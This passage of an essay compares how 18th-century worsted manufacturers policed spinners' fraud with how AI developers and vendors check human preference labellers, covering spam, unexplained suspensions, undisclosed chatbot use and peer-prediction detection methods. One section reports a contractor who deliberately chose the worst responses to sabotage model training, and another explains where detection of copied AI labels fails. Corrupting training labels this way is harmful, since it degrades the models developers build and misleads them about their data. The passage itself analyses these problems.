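Whatever the rival does, the manufacturer makes £2 more by overlooking short hanks. The same is true for the rival, so both overlook them and make £7 each, although each would have made £10 if both had prosecuted. Two neighbours might keep an agreement to prosecute, especially if each could see what the other was doing. But Yorkshire had a very large number of master manufacturers, and a Leeds newspaper blamed the "rivalship" between them for the scheme's troubles.

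By 1776 inspection had collapsed. The *Leeds Intelligencer* reported that manufacturers did not dare to prosecute "for fear of becoming unpopular among the spinners and losing their work". The report appeared a few months before Parliament passed a new law, when the law's supporters had good reason to exaggerate the problem. But it fits what the Norwich yarnmakers had said eighty years earlier, when they argued against being held responsible for their spinners.

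The Worsted Act of 1777, which covered Yorkshire, Lancashire and Cheshire, stopped manufacturers from opting out of the inspection system. A general meeting of manufacturers elected a committee, which chose and directed the inspectors, and local magistrates licensed them. Worsted manufacturers could claim back part of the duty on the soap they used, and the committee took its expenses out of these refunds, so even manufacturers who disliked the inspectors paid for them. Spinners presumably also had less reason to prefer working for such a manufacturer, since an inspector could now prosecute them without his approval.

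*The Industrial Revolution* points out that the Act let masters combine to prosecute fraud while the law still forbade workmen to combine. The biggest manufacturers controlled the committee's daily business, and no spinner had a say in it.

*Resistance from the Margins* (2006), a study of the Yorkshire spinners, treats their taking of wool and yarn as a form of everyday resistance, and argues that its scale led manufacturers to set up the inspectorate. Styles puts more weight on the manufacturers' failure to act together. The two accounts are compatible, since spinners could get away with more when manufacturers were competing for their labour.

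### Why the same scheme worked in East Anglia

The yarnmakers of East Anglia copied the Yorkshire subscription in 1768, and theirs lasted. The *Norwich Mercury* reported one conviction for false and short reeling in 1766, none in 1767, eighteen in 1769 and twenty-seven in 1770.

They appointed inspectors because the Norwich weavers insisted, and by this time the weavers were in a stronger position to insist. The weavers had begun to buy yarn from Ireland, which supplied about a sixth of what the city used by the 1770s. A small group of large merchant-manufacturers was also coming to dominate the trade, and they could probably act together more easily than five hundred small masters had.

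Yarnmakers in East Anglia could also more easily replace a spinner they prosecuted, because the Norwich industry had stopped growing and the Essex one was in decline. Yorkshire's industry was still expanding and used little Irish yarn. It's difficult to separate these causes with only two regions to compare, but the inspectors' methods can't explain the difference, because East Anglia had borrowed them from Yorkshire.

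Most of the worsted-spinning counties in the East Midlands and East Anglia later obtained Worsted Acts, with Norfolk and Norwich the last in 1791. Styles suggests that the secure income from the soap duty may have attracted them, even where their subscriptions were working.

### From whipping to five shillings

Parliament first made false and short reeling an offence throughout England in 1703. A convicted spinner had to pay double the damage she had caused. If she couldn't, she faced fourteen days' hard labour and a whipping. The law was temporary and lapsed after a few years. The *Woollen, etc., Manufacturers Act 1710* describes it as having been "found of good Use", a view that no doubt came from employers.

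In 1749 Parliament passed the *Frauds by Workmen Act 1748*, which let magistrates order hard labour and whipping without first giving the spinner a chance to pay. The Act begins with a summary of the earlier rules, under which half of the money from offenders went to the injured employer and half to the poor of the parish, and both sides could appeal. Styles doubts that the Act much changed how magistrates treated spinners in practice.

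Double damages could be a tiny sum. Betty Dagnell's hank was 35 yards short, which in yarn of twenty-four hanks to the pound weighs a twenty-fourth of an ounce. Wool cost about 2¼ pence an ounce in Gloucestershire in 1774, so the missing wool was worth less than a tenth of a penny. An employer would have had to prove many short hanks to recover even the cost of his journey to the magistrate in damages, though the law also let him claim the costs of prosecution.

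In 1774 the members of Parliament for Norwich, Norfolk and Suffolk promoted a further Act, which replaced the whipping and hard labour with a fine of five shillings for a first offence. According to its preamble, the old penalties were so severe that they had discouraged employers from prosecuting and put honest, industrious people off spinning. Styles adds that courts were giving up the public whipping of women in general during these years.

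Five shillings was mild only by comparison. It was 60 pence, three weeks' earnings for a woman who made 20 pence a week, and more than three hundred times the doubled value of the wool missing from Dagnell's hank. The law also did not stay mild for everyone. *Policing the Factory* states that most of the people whom the Worsted Committee's inspectors prosecuted between 1777 and 1968 spent a month in prison, although by the later part of that period they were working in mills.

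The preamble's reasoning is sound in principle, because a selfish person weighs the severity of a punishment by the chance of receiving it. If whipping is four times as bad as a five-shilling forfeit, but employers are so reluctant to have women whipped that they prosecute a fifth as often, the harsher law deters less. But convictions in East Anglia itself rose steeply in 1769 and 1770, while the old penalties were still in force. Paid inspectors may have been less reluctant to prosecute than the spinners' employers, or magistrates may already have been choosing the milder penalties.

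If a spinner kept an ounce of wool from each pound, spun three pounds a week and sold the stolen wool to an illegal buyer for a penny an ounce, she made 3 pence a week from the theft. For a 60-pence forfeit to deter her, inspectors had to catch her about once every twenty weeks, or 2.6 times a year.

Cheshire averaged fifty-six convictions a year between 1778 and 1782. About twenty-two habitual offenders, each convicted 2.6 times a year, would account for that number. The county very probably had more than twenty-two, in which case most of them risked less than they gained. The calculation leaves out disgrace, lost work and any heavier penalty for a second offence, and spinners may also have overestimated the risk after seeing a neighbour fined. But it suggests that the inspectors could not have kept spinners honest through fines alone, and that many spinners wound full hanks for other reasons.

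### What the convictions measured

Convictions in Cheshire rose steeply under the inspectors, more because of the policing than because of any change in the yarn. The rise was probably even steeper in the West Riding of Yorkshire, where there were well over two hundred convictions in 1780 alone.

The reverse happened in the nineteenth century. *Crime, custom and culture* describes an employers' association in Yorkshire that decided in 1856 not to pay for an inspector at Holmfirth. Its prosecutions, mostly for embezzling woollen and worsted materials, fell from an average of thirty-five a year between 1850 and 1854 to eleven a year between 1856 and 1866. Changes in the trade may explain some of the fall, but the association was also spending less on catching workers, which is a more likely explanation than workers becoming more honest.

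Vendors' removal rates are also hard to interpret. A vendor that removes 5 per cent of its labellers in a month may have careless labellers, strict tests, or tests that fail many careful people. A vendor that removes nobody may not be checking the work.

### The vendor's position

If a developer that buys labels resembles a Norwich weaver, its vendor resembles a yarnmaker. A developer that recruits and pays its own labellers is closer to an Essex manufacturer. It still has trouble recognising careless work, but no middleman profits from passing it on.

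How a vendor charges affects how much it gains by passing on careless work. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies for investors, describes Scale AI as charging per task and marking up the cost of labour, which leaves more than half of its revenue as gross margin. Sacra's examples are prices for labelling images, and contracts for preference labels may well differ. A vendor that charges this way earns as much from a careless label as from a careful one, if the customer accepts both.

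If a vendor were paid $1.50 each for 100,000 labels and gave the labellers 75 cents per label, it would have $75,000 left. If a tenth of the labels were careless, it might spend $12,500 finding the people responsible and $7,500 replacing their work. It could keep that $20,000 by delivering the labels as they are.

A vendor that cares only about money and has only this contract to lose has a reason to check the work if checking reduces the risk of losing the $75,000 by at least 27 percentage points. If the vendor hopes for ten contracts of the same size, a reduction of under 3 points is enough. The prospect of further business can therefore make a vendor careful, but only if the developer is likely to notice the difference.

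The developer is more likely to notice careless work if it tests deliveries on arrival, as the Norwich searchers did. It could hide its own golden questions in the material it sends out, without telling the vendor which they are, and use the share answered wrongly to judge how careful the work was across the whole delivery. But unless the vendor passes on a record of who gave each label, the developer will be no better able to identify a careless labeller than a Norwich searcher was to identify the spinner.

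### Spam in a project for Google

In 2025 the business magazine *Inc.* reported that Scale AI had lost control of quality in a project to train Google's AI systems. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises the findings for the technology site Futurism. The project, called "Bulba Experts", was supposed to use experts in the relevant subjects. Internal documents describe eleven months between March 2023 and April 2024 in which contributors flooded it with what the company called spam, including gibberish, false information and reasoning they got from ChatGPT.

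Former contractors told *Inc.* that many spammers got paid anyway, because there were too many to catch. A former manager of a work queue at Remotasks, Scale AI's subsidiary, said that clients asked for people with particular degrees but nobody checked whether workers had them. The manager also recalled that the department that assigned workers had added 800 spammers to the team at once.

Scale AI rejected the story as full of inaccuracies. A spokesperson said the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". This reply is about what Google received, while the former workers were mostly describing what contributors submitted. Both could be accurate, because a vendor can pay for a lot of rubbish and still throw most of it away before delivery. Landymore's account doesn't show how much got through, but the manager's complaint that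 there weren't enough people to track spammers down gives some reason to doubt that all of it was caught.

Google stopped working with Scale AI only after Meta paid about $14 billion for 49 per cent of the company in June 2025, more than a year after the period covered by the documents. Google may not have known about the spam, or may have been satisfied with what it received. *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) reports that OpenAI also began to wind down its work with Scale AI within days of the investment.

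OpenAI had relied on Scale AI for only a small part of this work, which must have made leaving easier. Irish yarn had given the Norwich weavers a similar freedom. But the timing suggests that both developers were reacting to a competitor's stake in their supplier rather than to bad labels. A vendor watching this would learn that customers can leave quickly, but not necessarily that they leave over quality.

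### Can a removed labeller start again?

Some of the people Scale AI caught reportedly came back by using a VPN, which hides where a user is connecting from. A labeller may be able to rejoin the same vendor under a new account, whereas a spinner who lost one master's work had to find another master.

There seems to be no public evidence that vendors tell each other which labellers they have removed, or that they have anything like the Yorkshire manufacturers' common inspectorate. If they do neither, a labeller removed by one vendor can apply to the next, and each vendor pays separately to discover the same cheat. A vendor that did share its records would be helping its competitors at its own expense. Manufacturers stopped subscribing to the inspectorate in the 1770s for roughly the same reason.

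The labour market is very different, though. Spinners were scarce in Yorkshire, whereas ordinary labellers seem to be plentiful. A language worker in Portugal told AlgorithmWatch that tasks on Outlier had become hard to get because so many people had joined, and that some stayed up all night to claim them. A vendor has little need to worry about becoming unpopular when it can replace a labeller within a day.

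This may not hold for specialists. A vendor that has promised a customer several hundred people with advanced degrees could find them as scarce as good spinners were in 1776, and would be similarly tempted not to check them too closely. The account of the Google project is consistent with this, since the missing checks were on the qualifications the customer had asked for.

Scale AI's attempts to get rid of spammers were sometimes crude. According to Landymore, some internal memos called for refusing or removing contributors from whole countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. This spares the vendor from judging anyone's work, but careful labellers in those countries lose their jobs along with the careless ones and can do nothing to avoid it. A determined spammer can get around the ban by using a VPN to appear to be somewhere else.

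A shared register of removed labellers would be harder to evade if vendors also checked people's identities. But the register would make each wrongful removal much more serious, because the labeller could not find work with any member. If one failed test were enough to be listed, about a third of the people on the register in the earlier illustration would be careful labellers who had failed through bad luck.

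### Suspended without pay

A data worker in India told AlgorithmWatch that they had compared pairs of answers for Outlier for about five hours a day over around three days. The first $5 had not arrived after a week, but the worker carried on and earned perhaps $20 to $30 altogether. Outlier then emailed to say that the worker had breached its policy, and suspended the account. The worker asked why, got no proper answer and was never paid. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch's accusations of wage theft but would not answer its specific questions.

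This is one person's account, and the worker may have broken a rule, but without an explanation neither the worker nor anyone else can tell. A spinner accused of short reeling, by contrast, knew what she was accused of.

Vendors do make such mistakes. In 2025 Business Insider found thousands of pages of Scale AI's internal files open to anyone who had the link. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that some of the files listed workers as cheating, while others dealt with pay disputes and contractors the company had "mistakenly banned". Outsiders could also edit some of the files, and if these included the lists of supposed cheats, a stranger could have added a name.

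The files show that Scale AI recognised some of its errors, but not how many it missed, and workers find it hard to point out the missed ones. The Communications Workers of America include unclear evaluation measures and loss of access to work among the problems American data workers face. Labellers at Outlier also sign non-disclosure agreements and may not discuss project details with outsiders. This protects the customer's secrets but makes it harder for people who have lost their accounts to find out whether the same thing happened to others.

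A vendor that can withhold pay has a conflict of interest. Under the *Frauds by Workmen Act 1748*, an employer got half of the money that a convicted worker had to pay, but a magistrate decided whether the worker was guilty. A vendor that suspends a labeller makes the decision itself and keeps all of the money it withholds. If it also delivers the labels to the customer, it makes more from that labeller than from anyone it pays. AlgorithmWatch does not report whether the vendor delivered or discarded the Indian worker's labels, and a labeller has no way to check.

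The old system's right of appeal can't have been much use to a woman who earned 3 or 4 pence a day. *Policing the Factory* also notes that employers dismissed many more workers than they prosecuted, without any legal process. Some American labellers can at least go to court now. In December 2024 Steve McKinney, a former contractor, sued Scale AI in San Francisco, alleging among other things that it had promised $25 an hour and paid only part of that. But a lawsuit is a slow way to recover $30, and it is especially impractical for a worker in another country.

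### What harsher penalties do to careful people

The usual deterrence calculation assumes that only the guilty get caught. When tests make mistakes, careful labellers face some of the risk too, and this changes how large a penalty has to be. Let p be the chance that a careless labeller fails a test, f the chance that a careful one does, L the loss from failing and g the gain from carelessness. Being careful reduces the expected loss from pL to fL, so the penalty deters a selfish labeller only if

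(p − f) × L ≥ g.

If a labeller could gain $60 a week by skimming, a penalty of about $67 would be enough to deter it with a good weekly test, which 95 per cent of careless labellers and 5 per cent of careful ones fail. The penalty would cost a careful labeller an average of $3.33 a week. With a poor test, which 30 per cent of careless labellers and 20 per cent of careful ones fail, the penalty would have to be $600 and would cost a careful labeller an average of $120 a week. That is more than a quarter of the $435 that someone at both the median wage and the median hours in the Communications Workers' survey would earn.

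Many careful people would leave rather than work on those terms, much as the preamble of 1774 described honest people giving up spinning. Some careless people would stay, particularly if they knew how to open another account. Harsher penalties could then leave the vendor with worse labellers.

The formula also shows why a heavier penalty was easier to justify when yarn was measured on a reel than it is when an expert judges the work. Few spinners with full hanks would fail a remeasurement, so f was close to zero for them, though a woman with a slightly undersized reel might be convicted without having meant to cheat. A test based on a handful of disputed preferences has a much higher f, and a vendor that responds to this uncertainty by raising L penalizes careful people for the poor quality of the test.

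Better tests would allow milder penalties, but they cost the vendor money, whereas suspending a labeller costs it very little when others are waiting for tasks. A developer could change this by writing protections into the contract, which might require the vendor to pay labellers for every label it delivers and to have a second person, who does not know the first result, retest a labeller before removing them. The vendor could also show labellers the golden questions they missed and then stop using those questions, though a few experts would have to replace each one.

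## Labellers who let an AI tool do the judging

Vendors seem to dismiss labellers more readily for undisclosed AI use than for almost anything else. Undisclosed AI use means submitting an AI tool's output or judgement as one's own, against the rules of the job. A labeller comparing two answers about how long cooked rice keeps would break the rules by asking a chatbot which is better and submitting its choice as their own, even if that choice was correct.

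Clicking at random is inattention, because nobody has judged the answers. Choosing the answer with the wrong number of days in order to make the model worse is sabotage. If the instructions let labellers look up food-safety advice with an AI search tool, a labeller who does so before making up their own mind is using permitted assistance.

Projects set different limits on the use of AI. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which combined human and AI preference labels, the guideline for human labellers had passages about AI use that the researchers removed before giving it to AI models. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers about written answers from online workers. Of the 120 who gave an opinion on when workers may use AI, 14 said never and another 61 could accept it for some purposes, most often for correcting grammar.

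### Dismissals on OpenAI projects

In September 2026 404 Media reported that several contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) draws on interviews with three contractors and on internal documents, one of which puts the number of contractors on some projects at more than ten thousand. One contractor said they saw people using AI "all the time" and that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands.

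Nobody has published the number of dismissals, so this is only an impression of how common they are. If a hundred people were caught among ten thousand, that would be 1 per cent, but it might seem like tons to a colleague who kept hearing about them.

Some contractors review other contractors' work, which includes checking it for AI use. Their instructions forbid AI detectors, which OpenAI's project documents call unreliable. The reviewers cannot use AI themselves, even to translate or correct their grammar. They look at writing style and speed, and have to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". They must not tell a contractor what made them suspicious, since that would help people hide their AI use.

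Some evidence supports the ban on detectors. *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) reports that a commercial detector recognised six of ten summaries the researchers had made with ChatGPT. It also notes that OpenAI's own detector at the time caught only 26 per cent of AI-written texts. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) cites later studies that found detectors unreliable, and one in which human raters did only slightly better than chance.

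That last finding is a problem for reviewers, who are human raters too. But they have the advantage of seeing many pieces of work by the same person, and a habit repeated across fifty comments may be stronger evidence than the same habit in one. One contractor told Cox that when people post an example in a work chat and ask whether it is AI, the answer is usually yes. Those suspicions may be well founded, or people who spend their days looking for AI may see it where there is none.

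Two of the contractors worked for Mercor. The company told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detection, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. It did not specify in its statement what counts as confirmation.

One contractor admitted using AI and shared what they presented as their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. "I'm not a bad person or worker," they told Cox, explaining that they needed a boost and felt no joy in the job. An admission settles whether a contractor used AI, but a contractor who denies it has to answer the charge without knowing the evidence.

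The reviewers' methods also suit written work better than preference labels submitted alone, which have no writing style to examine. Project Lily contractors write summaries and criticisms as well as giving ratings, so their reviewers have some prose to check.

### Choosing the worst answer on purpose

Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies. This person sometimes chose the worst response to sabotage the training, and at other times paid no attention and chose at random. At first they had felt guilty about doing this kind of work. They were not sure how much difference they made, since hundreds of others were also rating responses.

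Their doubt is reasonable. Suppose that 80 per cent of careful people prefer answer A. If 5 per cent of labellers always choose the answer they think is worse, A's share falls to 77 per cent. If the same 5 per cent toss a coin instead, it falls to 78.5 per cent. A saboteur therefore does twice as much damage as someone who guesses, but one saboteur among several hundred labellers barely changes the result.

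Consistent sabotage is also easy to detect, because someone who always chose the worst answer would get nearly every golden question wrong, while someone guessing would get half right. Cox's contractor is only one person, so we can't tell from their account how common sabotage is.

### How common is AI use?

The first measurements date from 2023, when Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Mechanical Turk a dollar to summarise a medical abstract in about a hundred words. They trained a detector specifically for this task, and it worked much better than general ones. It classed 21 of the 46 summaries (46 per cent) as AI-made, or 15 (33 per cent) under a stricter threshold. It flagged none of the five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything. With so few summaries, the true share could have been well outside the range of 33 to 46 per cent.

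About a month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) gave a similar task to 168 people on Prolific and estimated that around 30 per cent had used AI (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*). They then tried to prevent it in an experiment with 720 people. The estimate was 27.6 per cent with no precautions. It fell to 15.9 per cent when the researchers directly asked people not to use AI and showed them the abstract as an image, so that they could not copy the text. Asking people more vaguely to write summaries in their own words had little effect.

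The 15.9 per cent figure measures cheating, because those workers had been clearly told not to use AI. The higher figures come from workers who had no such instruction, so their use of AI was not cheating. Of the 31 workers with the strongest evidence against them, only 11 admitted using AI.

The AI-made summaries kept 40 per cent of the keywords that carried essential information, compared with 31 per cent for summaries classed as human. But they were also much more alike, scoring 46 per cent on a measure of similarity against 27 per cent. Human summaries written after a direct request not to use AI kept fewer keywords, perhaps because some people who would otherwise have used AI wrote hurried summaries of their own.

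In July and August 2025 Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy. They looked for AI use in the answers and in records of typing and pasting. They estimated that the rate of AI use ranged from under 10 per cent on Prolific to over 80 per cent on Mechanical Turk. When they asked fifty people on Prolific not to use AI, they found no sign that anyone had. On Mechanical Turk they disabled copying and pasting for one group, and data quality fell.

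Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used AI, and Mechanical Turk already had a reputation for poor data, but the gap between the platforms is still too large to ignore. Every participant had an approval rate above 98 per cent for earlier work, so a good record on a platform evidently gives little protection.

Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 people, including 100 researchers who had collected written answers from online workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-made responses. The share was 60 per cent among those with more than five years' experience, who may have run more studies or become better at noticing. Researchers worried about the problem were probably more willing to take part. Nine respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey, which did not forbid it.

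Fully automated workers seem to be rare so far, at least on Prolific. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a March 2026 study by Çelebi and colleagues, in which 98 per cent of Prolific respondents passed a video check that only 17 per cent of AI agents could pass. The check rules out most programs working alone, but not people who watch the video themselves and ask a chatbot about everything else.

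No published study seems to have measured how often labellers use AI to choose preference labels. The studies above all looked at writing, and their results may not carry over. Choosing between two answers takes much less effort than writing a summary, so a labeller has less to gain from using AI. But a click leaves no text for a detector or a reviewer to examine, so AI use may also be harder to catch.

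### Why checks for carelessness may not catch it

Liu and colleagues model a careless labeller as someone who sometimes answers at random, which self-consistency checks and golden questions are good at detecting. A labeller who copies an AI tool isn't answering at random, so under this model they would usually pass both checks, though nobody seems to have tested this on working labellers.

In the earlier illustration, a labeller had to match their own choices on at least 98 of 107 repeated pairs, and a careful person would pass about 95 per cent of the time. If an AI tool made the same choice 97 per cent of the time when given a pair again, a labeller who copied it would pass more than 99 per cent of the time.

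Most golden questions should also be easy for an AI tool, because their answers are clear. Xu and Malkin note that language models can pass the usual attention checks in surveys, arguably better than people can.

A labeller who copies an AI tool could even score higher in expert review than one who judges carefully. In the earlier illustration, a careful labeller agreed with the expert on 65 per cent of pairs. If the tool always picked the more popular answer, a labeller who copied it would agree with the expert on 77 per cent, because that is how often the expert picked the more popular answer.

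Real AI tools are less reliable than this, but the example is plausible. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) compared human preference labels with labels from GPT-4, released in 2023. GPT-4's labels were more closely related to a person's than two experts' labels were to each other.

Stricter checks for carelessness could therefore lead hurried labellers to stop guessing and work more carefully, but could also lead some of them to use a chatbot.

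### Comparing labellers with one another

Peer prediction is a way of scoring workers without knowing the right answers. It measures how much one person's answers reveal about other people's. In a simple version, a worker gains a point when their answer matches a colleague's answer to the same question, and loses a point when it matches the colleague's answer to a different question.

The subtraction stops people from earning points by giving the same answer every time. If 95 per cent of online comments are harmless, someone who marks every comment "harmless" will usually agree with a careful colleague. But they will agree just as often with the colleague's labels for different comments, so their score is zero.

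AI copying defeats this simple version. Two people who copy the same tool agree more often on the same question than on different ones, just as two careful people do. Zhang and colleagues' method, which one could call conditioned peer prediction, removes the agreement that the developer's own AI model can account for. For preference labels with two possible choices, it works like this:

1. The developer has an AI model judge the pairs, or a sample of them.
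2. The developer puts the pairs where the model picks A in one group and those where it picks B in another.
3. Within a group, a labeller gains a point for making the same choice as a colleague on the same pair.
4. The labeller loses a point if that choice matches the colleague's choice on a different pair from the same group.
5. The developer averages the results over many comparisons, giving each group a weight that reflects its size.

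Suppose that in the group where the model picks A, people pick A 70 per cent of the time. A labeller who copies the model always picks A there. Their answer matches a colleague's 70 per cent of the time when both judge the same pair, and 70 per cent of the time when they judge different pairs, so they score 0.70 − 0.70 = 0.

Two careful labellers would match on different pairs only by chance, which happens 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent of the time. If they match on 72 per cent of shared pairs, each scores 0.72 − 0.58 = 0.14. They earn this because they sometimes see the same fault in an answer that the model picked. The same calculation gives scores for other kinds of labeller, if the colleague is careful:

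| Labeller | Matches on the same pair | Matches on different pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every pair carefully | 72 per cent | 58 per cent | 0.14 |
| Copies the AI model on half the pairs | 71 per cent | 64 per cent | 0.07 |
| Copies the AI model on every pair | 70 per cent | 70 per cent | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 0 |
| Always chooses the answer they think worse | 28 per cent | 42 per cent | −0.14 |

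The developer would need about 230 shared pairs to tell the careful labeller from the copier with a 5 per cent risk of each mistake. About 110 would be enough if it compared each choice with many different pairs and took the average. This is similar to the number of repeats in a self-consistency check, and far fewer than the 2,800 expert reviews in the earlier illustration. But at least two people have to judge each pair, which doubles the cost for a developer who would otherwise buy one label.

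Pairs with an obvious winner don't help, because if everyone picks A, labellers' answers always match, both on the same pair and on different ones, and everyone scores zero. Only pairs on which people sometimes disagree with the AI model are informative, so the method requires the doubtful pairs that make poor golden questions.

### Where the method fails

In the example, the copier's tool always gives the same answer as the developer's model. Real tools vary from one run to the next, and they tend to vary on the same difficult pairs. Suppose two copiers' tools each pick A on 90 per cent of the pairs in the group, and match on 90 per cent of shared pairs. By chance they would match on 82 per cent, so each copier earns the difference, 0.08, from the other without reading anything.

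To deter every possible kind of cheating, the developer's model has to account for nearly all of this resemblance and nearly everything the copiers' tools reveal about the right answer. Zhang and colleagues tested both conditions by having five language models label the same data three times, with one set of labels standing for the developer's model and the other two for copiers' tools. Neither condition held. Even separate answers from the same model remained too much alike, and using a different model from the copier's often made things worse.

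A weaker assumption is enough against labellers who judge some pairs carefully and copy or guess on the rest. After allowing for the developer's model, two careful people's answers must be more informative about each other than a copier's answers are about those of another copier or a careful person. This assumption generally held when the developer used the same model as the copiers.

It failed once, for GPT-4 on preference labels. On Zhang and colleagues' scale, where zero means no relationship, two sets of GPT-4 labels scored 0.256 and two people's labels scored 0.225. Against the other four models, people scored higher on preference labels by only 0.04 to 0.05. The failure is serious because GPT-4 was the most capable of the five models and preference labels are the kind developers buy.

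Zhang and colleagues then replaced some of the labellers in real datasets with simulated cheats. These copied an AI model, chose at random, or nearly always gave the most common answer, and each kind made up at most a fifth of the labellers. The preference data covered 10,461 pairs, and each labeller had judged about 180 on average. When the copied model was GPT-4, the new method scored an honest labeller above a cheat 85 per cent of the time on average, compared with 70 per cent for the best older method.

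The method could do well here even though its assumption failed, probably because at least four-fifths of the labellers were not copying GPT-4. The scoring mostly compared copiers with non-copiers. If most labellers on a project copied the same tool, their answers would mostly match, and the careful minority could get lower scores.

For the other four models, an older method that estimates each labeller's error rates did at least as well on preference labels. Those models' choices were probably odd enough that labellers who copied them stood out. Conditioned peer prediction seems most useful when an AI tool judges much as people do, but that is also when its assumptions are most likely to fail. All five models are now old, and the results may differ for the tools labellers use today.

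A success rate of 85 per cent is also too low to justify dismissing people. Suppose there are 100 cheats among 1,000 labellers, and the scores of cheats and honest labellers follow bell curves of the same width. A cut-off that flagged 50 of the cheats would also flag about 64 honest labellers, more than half of everyone flagged. A vendor could still use the scores to decide whose work to examine more closely.

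The developer also has to guess which tool the cheats are using. Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating a score for each likely model and taking the lowest, reasoning that a copier will do badly against at least one of them. This worked well when they tested it with cheats who chose between two models. The developer can save money by having the AI model judge only half of the pairs, which was usually enough to beat the simple version of peer prediction.

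### When honest labellers see AI suggestions

Labellers can come to agree with an AI tool without cheating. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 people to mark the themes in quotations from community conversations in New York and Boston. Five people read each quotation. Some worked unaided, while others saw themes suggested by an AI model, which they could reject.

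In the main experiment, on the New York quotations, the unaided majority chose 40 per cent of the themes GPT-4 had suggested. When people could see the suggestions, the figure rose to between 81 and 87 per cent, depending on how the screen presented them. People accepted most of the suggestions even in the version that told them the suggestions came from AI.

People who saw suggestions were still working on the task. They spent 66 to 79 seconds on each quotation, compared with 54 seconds for people without suggestions, although they also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. About 12 per cent of answers to basic comprehension questions were wrong, and suggestions did not significantly change this. People with suggestions also felt more confident.

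GPT-4's suggestions changed the results considerably. Without them, a majority of labellers found the theme "basing decisions on data" in only 4 of the 200 New York quotations, compared with 19 when the suggestions appeared as text on the screen. Somebody studying why people got vaccinated could have reached a different conclusion.

Marking themes is a different task from choosing between two answers, so the effect on preference labels may be larger or smaller. But the experiment suggests that asking labellers who use AI assistance to think for themselves isn't enough to protect a developer's data. Time records and tests of understanding would have done little to reveal the problem. Agreement between labellers, which many buyers treat as a sign of quality, was higher with AI assistance. All five people agreed on 8 per cent of GPT-4's suggested themes when they worked unaided, and on 38 per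 cent when the themes were already highlighted on screen.

Conditioned peer prediction would probably give these people low scores as well. It can detect labellers who add little to what the AI model already provides, but it can't distinguish those who copied the model from those who considered its suggestion and found it convincing.

### Might the AI tool's labels be better?

A labeller who has used AI could reply that the developer got a better label, and sometimes this is true. A chatbot that looks up official advice may be right about cooked rice more often than a tired person relying on memory, and the AI-made summaries of 2023 kept more of the important facts.

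Whether a labeller's use of an AI tool matters depends on why the developer wanted a person to judge. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that developers use labels for different purposes and often fail to say which. Labellers may extend the developer's own views to cases it has no time to judge. They may give evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have some authority to decide how the model should behave, because they represent the public.

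If the developer only wants its own policy applied, an AI tool that follows the policy closely may do as well as a person. But the developer could run the tool itself, probably for much less than the labeller's fee, and would know which labels came from the tool. Some of the researchers whom Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed also argued that there is no reason to pay people if an AI model's output is good enough.

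For questions of fact, accuracy matters more than who supplied the answer, but answers copied from the same tool share its mistakes. If five labellers work independently and each is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority will be right 84 per cent of the time. If all five copy a tool that is right 80 per cent of the time, each label is more accurate than before, but the majority is right only 80 per cent of the time. A developer that believed these were five independent labels, each with 80 per cent accuracy, would expect the majority to be right 94 per cent of the time.

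Shared mistakes are especially harmful when the developer is trying to correct a fault that AI models have in common. One aim of Project Lily is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. If a labeller's chatbot also favours flattering answers, the labels may reward the behaviour that OpenAI is paying to remove. A majority vote among labellers who use the same chatbot will not correct this.

The labeller's reply is weakest when the developer wants to know what people like or think acceptable. An AI tool may predict this well on average, but it is likely to miss unusual tastes. The similarity of the AI-made summaries is some evidence for this. Where labellers are supposed to have authority, a good prediction isn't enough. Coyne thinks they can have authority only as a random or representative group whose decisions the developer has agreed to respect. A chatbot may choose sensibly, but it isn't a member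 of the public it would be speaking for.

In every case, a label is less useful if the labeller hides that an AI tool made it. A developer who knew this could check the label, give it less weight or leave it out.

### Coarse yarn sold as fine

Like a spinner who passed off coarse yarn as fine, a labeller who copies a chatbot is paid the higher rate for easier work. The workers' motives are similar, but their products are less comparable. Coarse yarn was worse for the manufacturer's purpose, and he could prove it with a reel and a pair of scales. But an AI-made label may be the same one the labeller would have chosen after ten minutes' thought.

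Suppose instead that the spinner had given the wool to a neighbour, who returned full hanks of the right fineness. The manufacturer would presumably have had little reason to complain, since he was buying yarn and did not much care who had spun it. Similarly, a developer who wants to know whether a sum is correct has little reason to mind if a labeller checks it with an AI tool. But if the developer wants to know which answer people prefer, an AI-made label is falsely presented as a person's judgement, even if the labeller would have chosen the same answer.

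Shared mistakes are closer to the problem faced by the manufacturer with no yardstick, who could not tell whether all his reels were short. Conditioned peer prediction is like buying a reel from a maker he suspects and checking whose hanks match it. The method works best when he has guessed the right maker.

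## Moving the work indoors or giving it to machines

An employer tired of policing home workers could bring them into a building and watch them, or buy a machine to do the work instead. Many factories did both at once, which makes it hard to say whether supervision or machinery mattered more. The difference is clearest among employers who did only one.

| | At home | Under the employer's roof |
|---|---|---|
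| By hand | Spinning wheel in a cottage | Handlooms in a weaving shed |
| By machine | Small spinning jenny in a cottage | Water frames in a mill |

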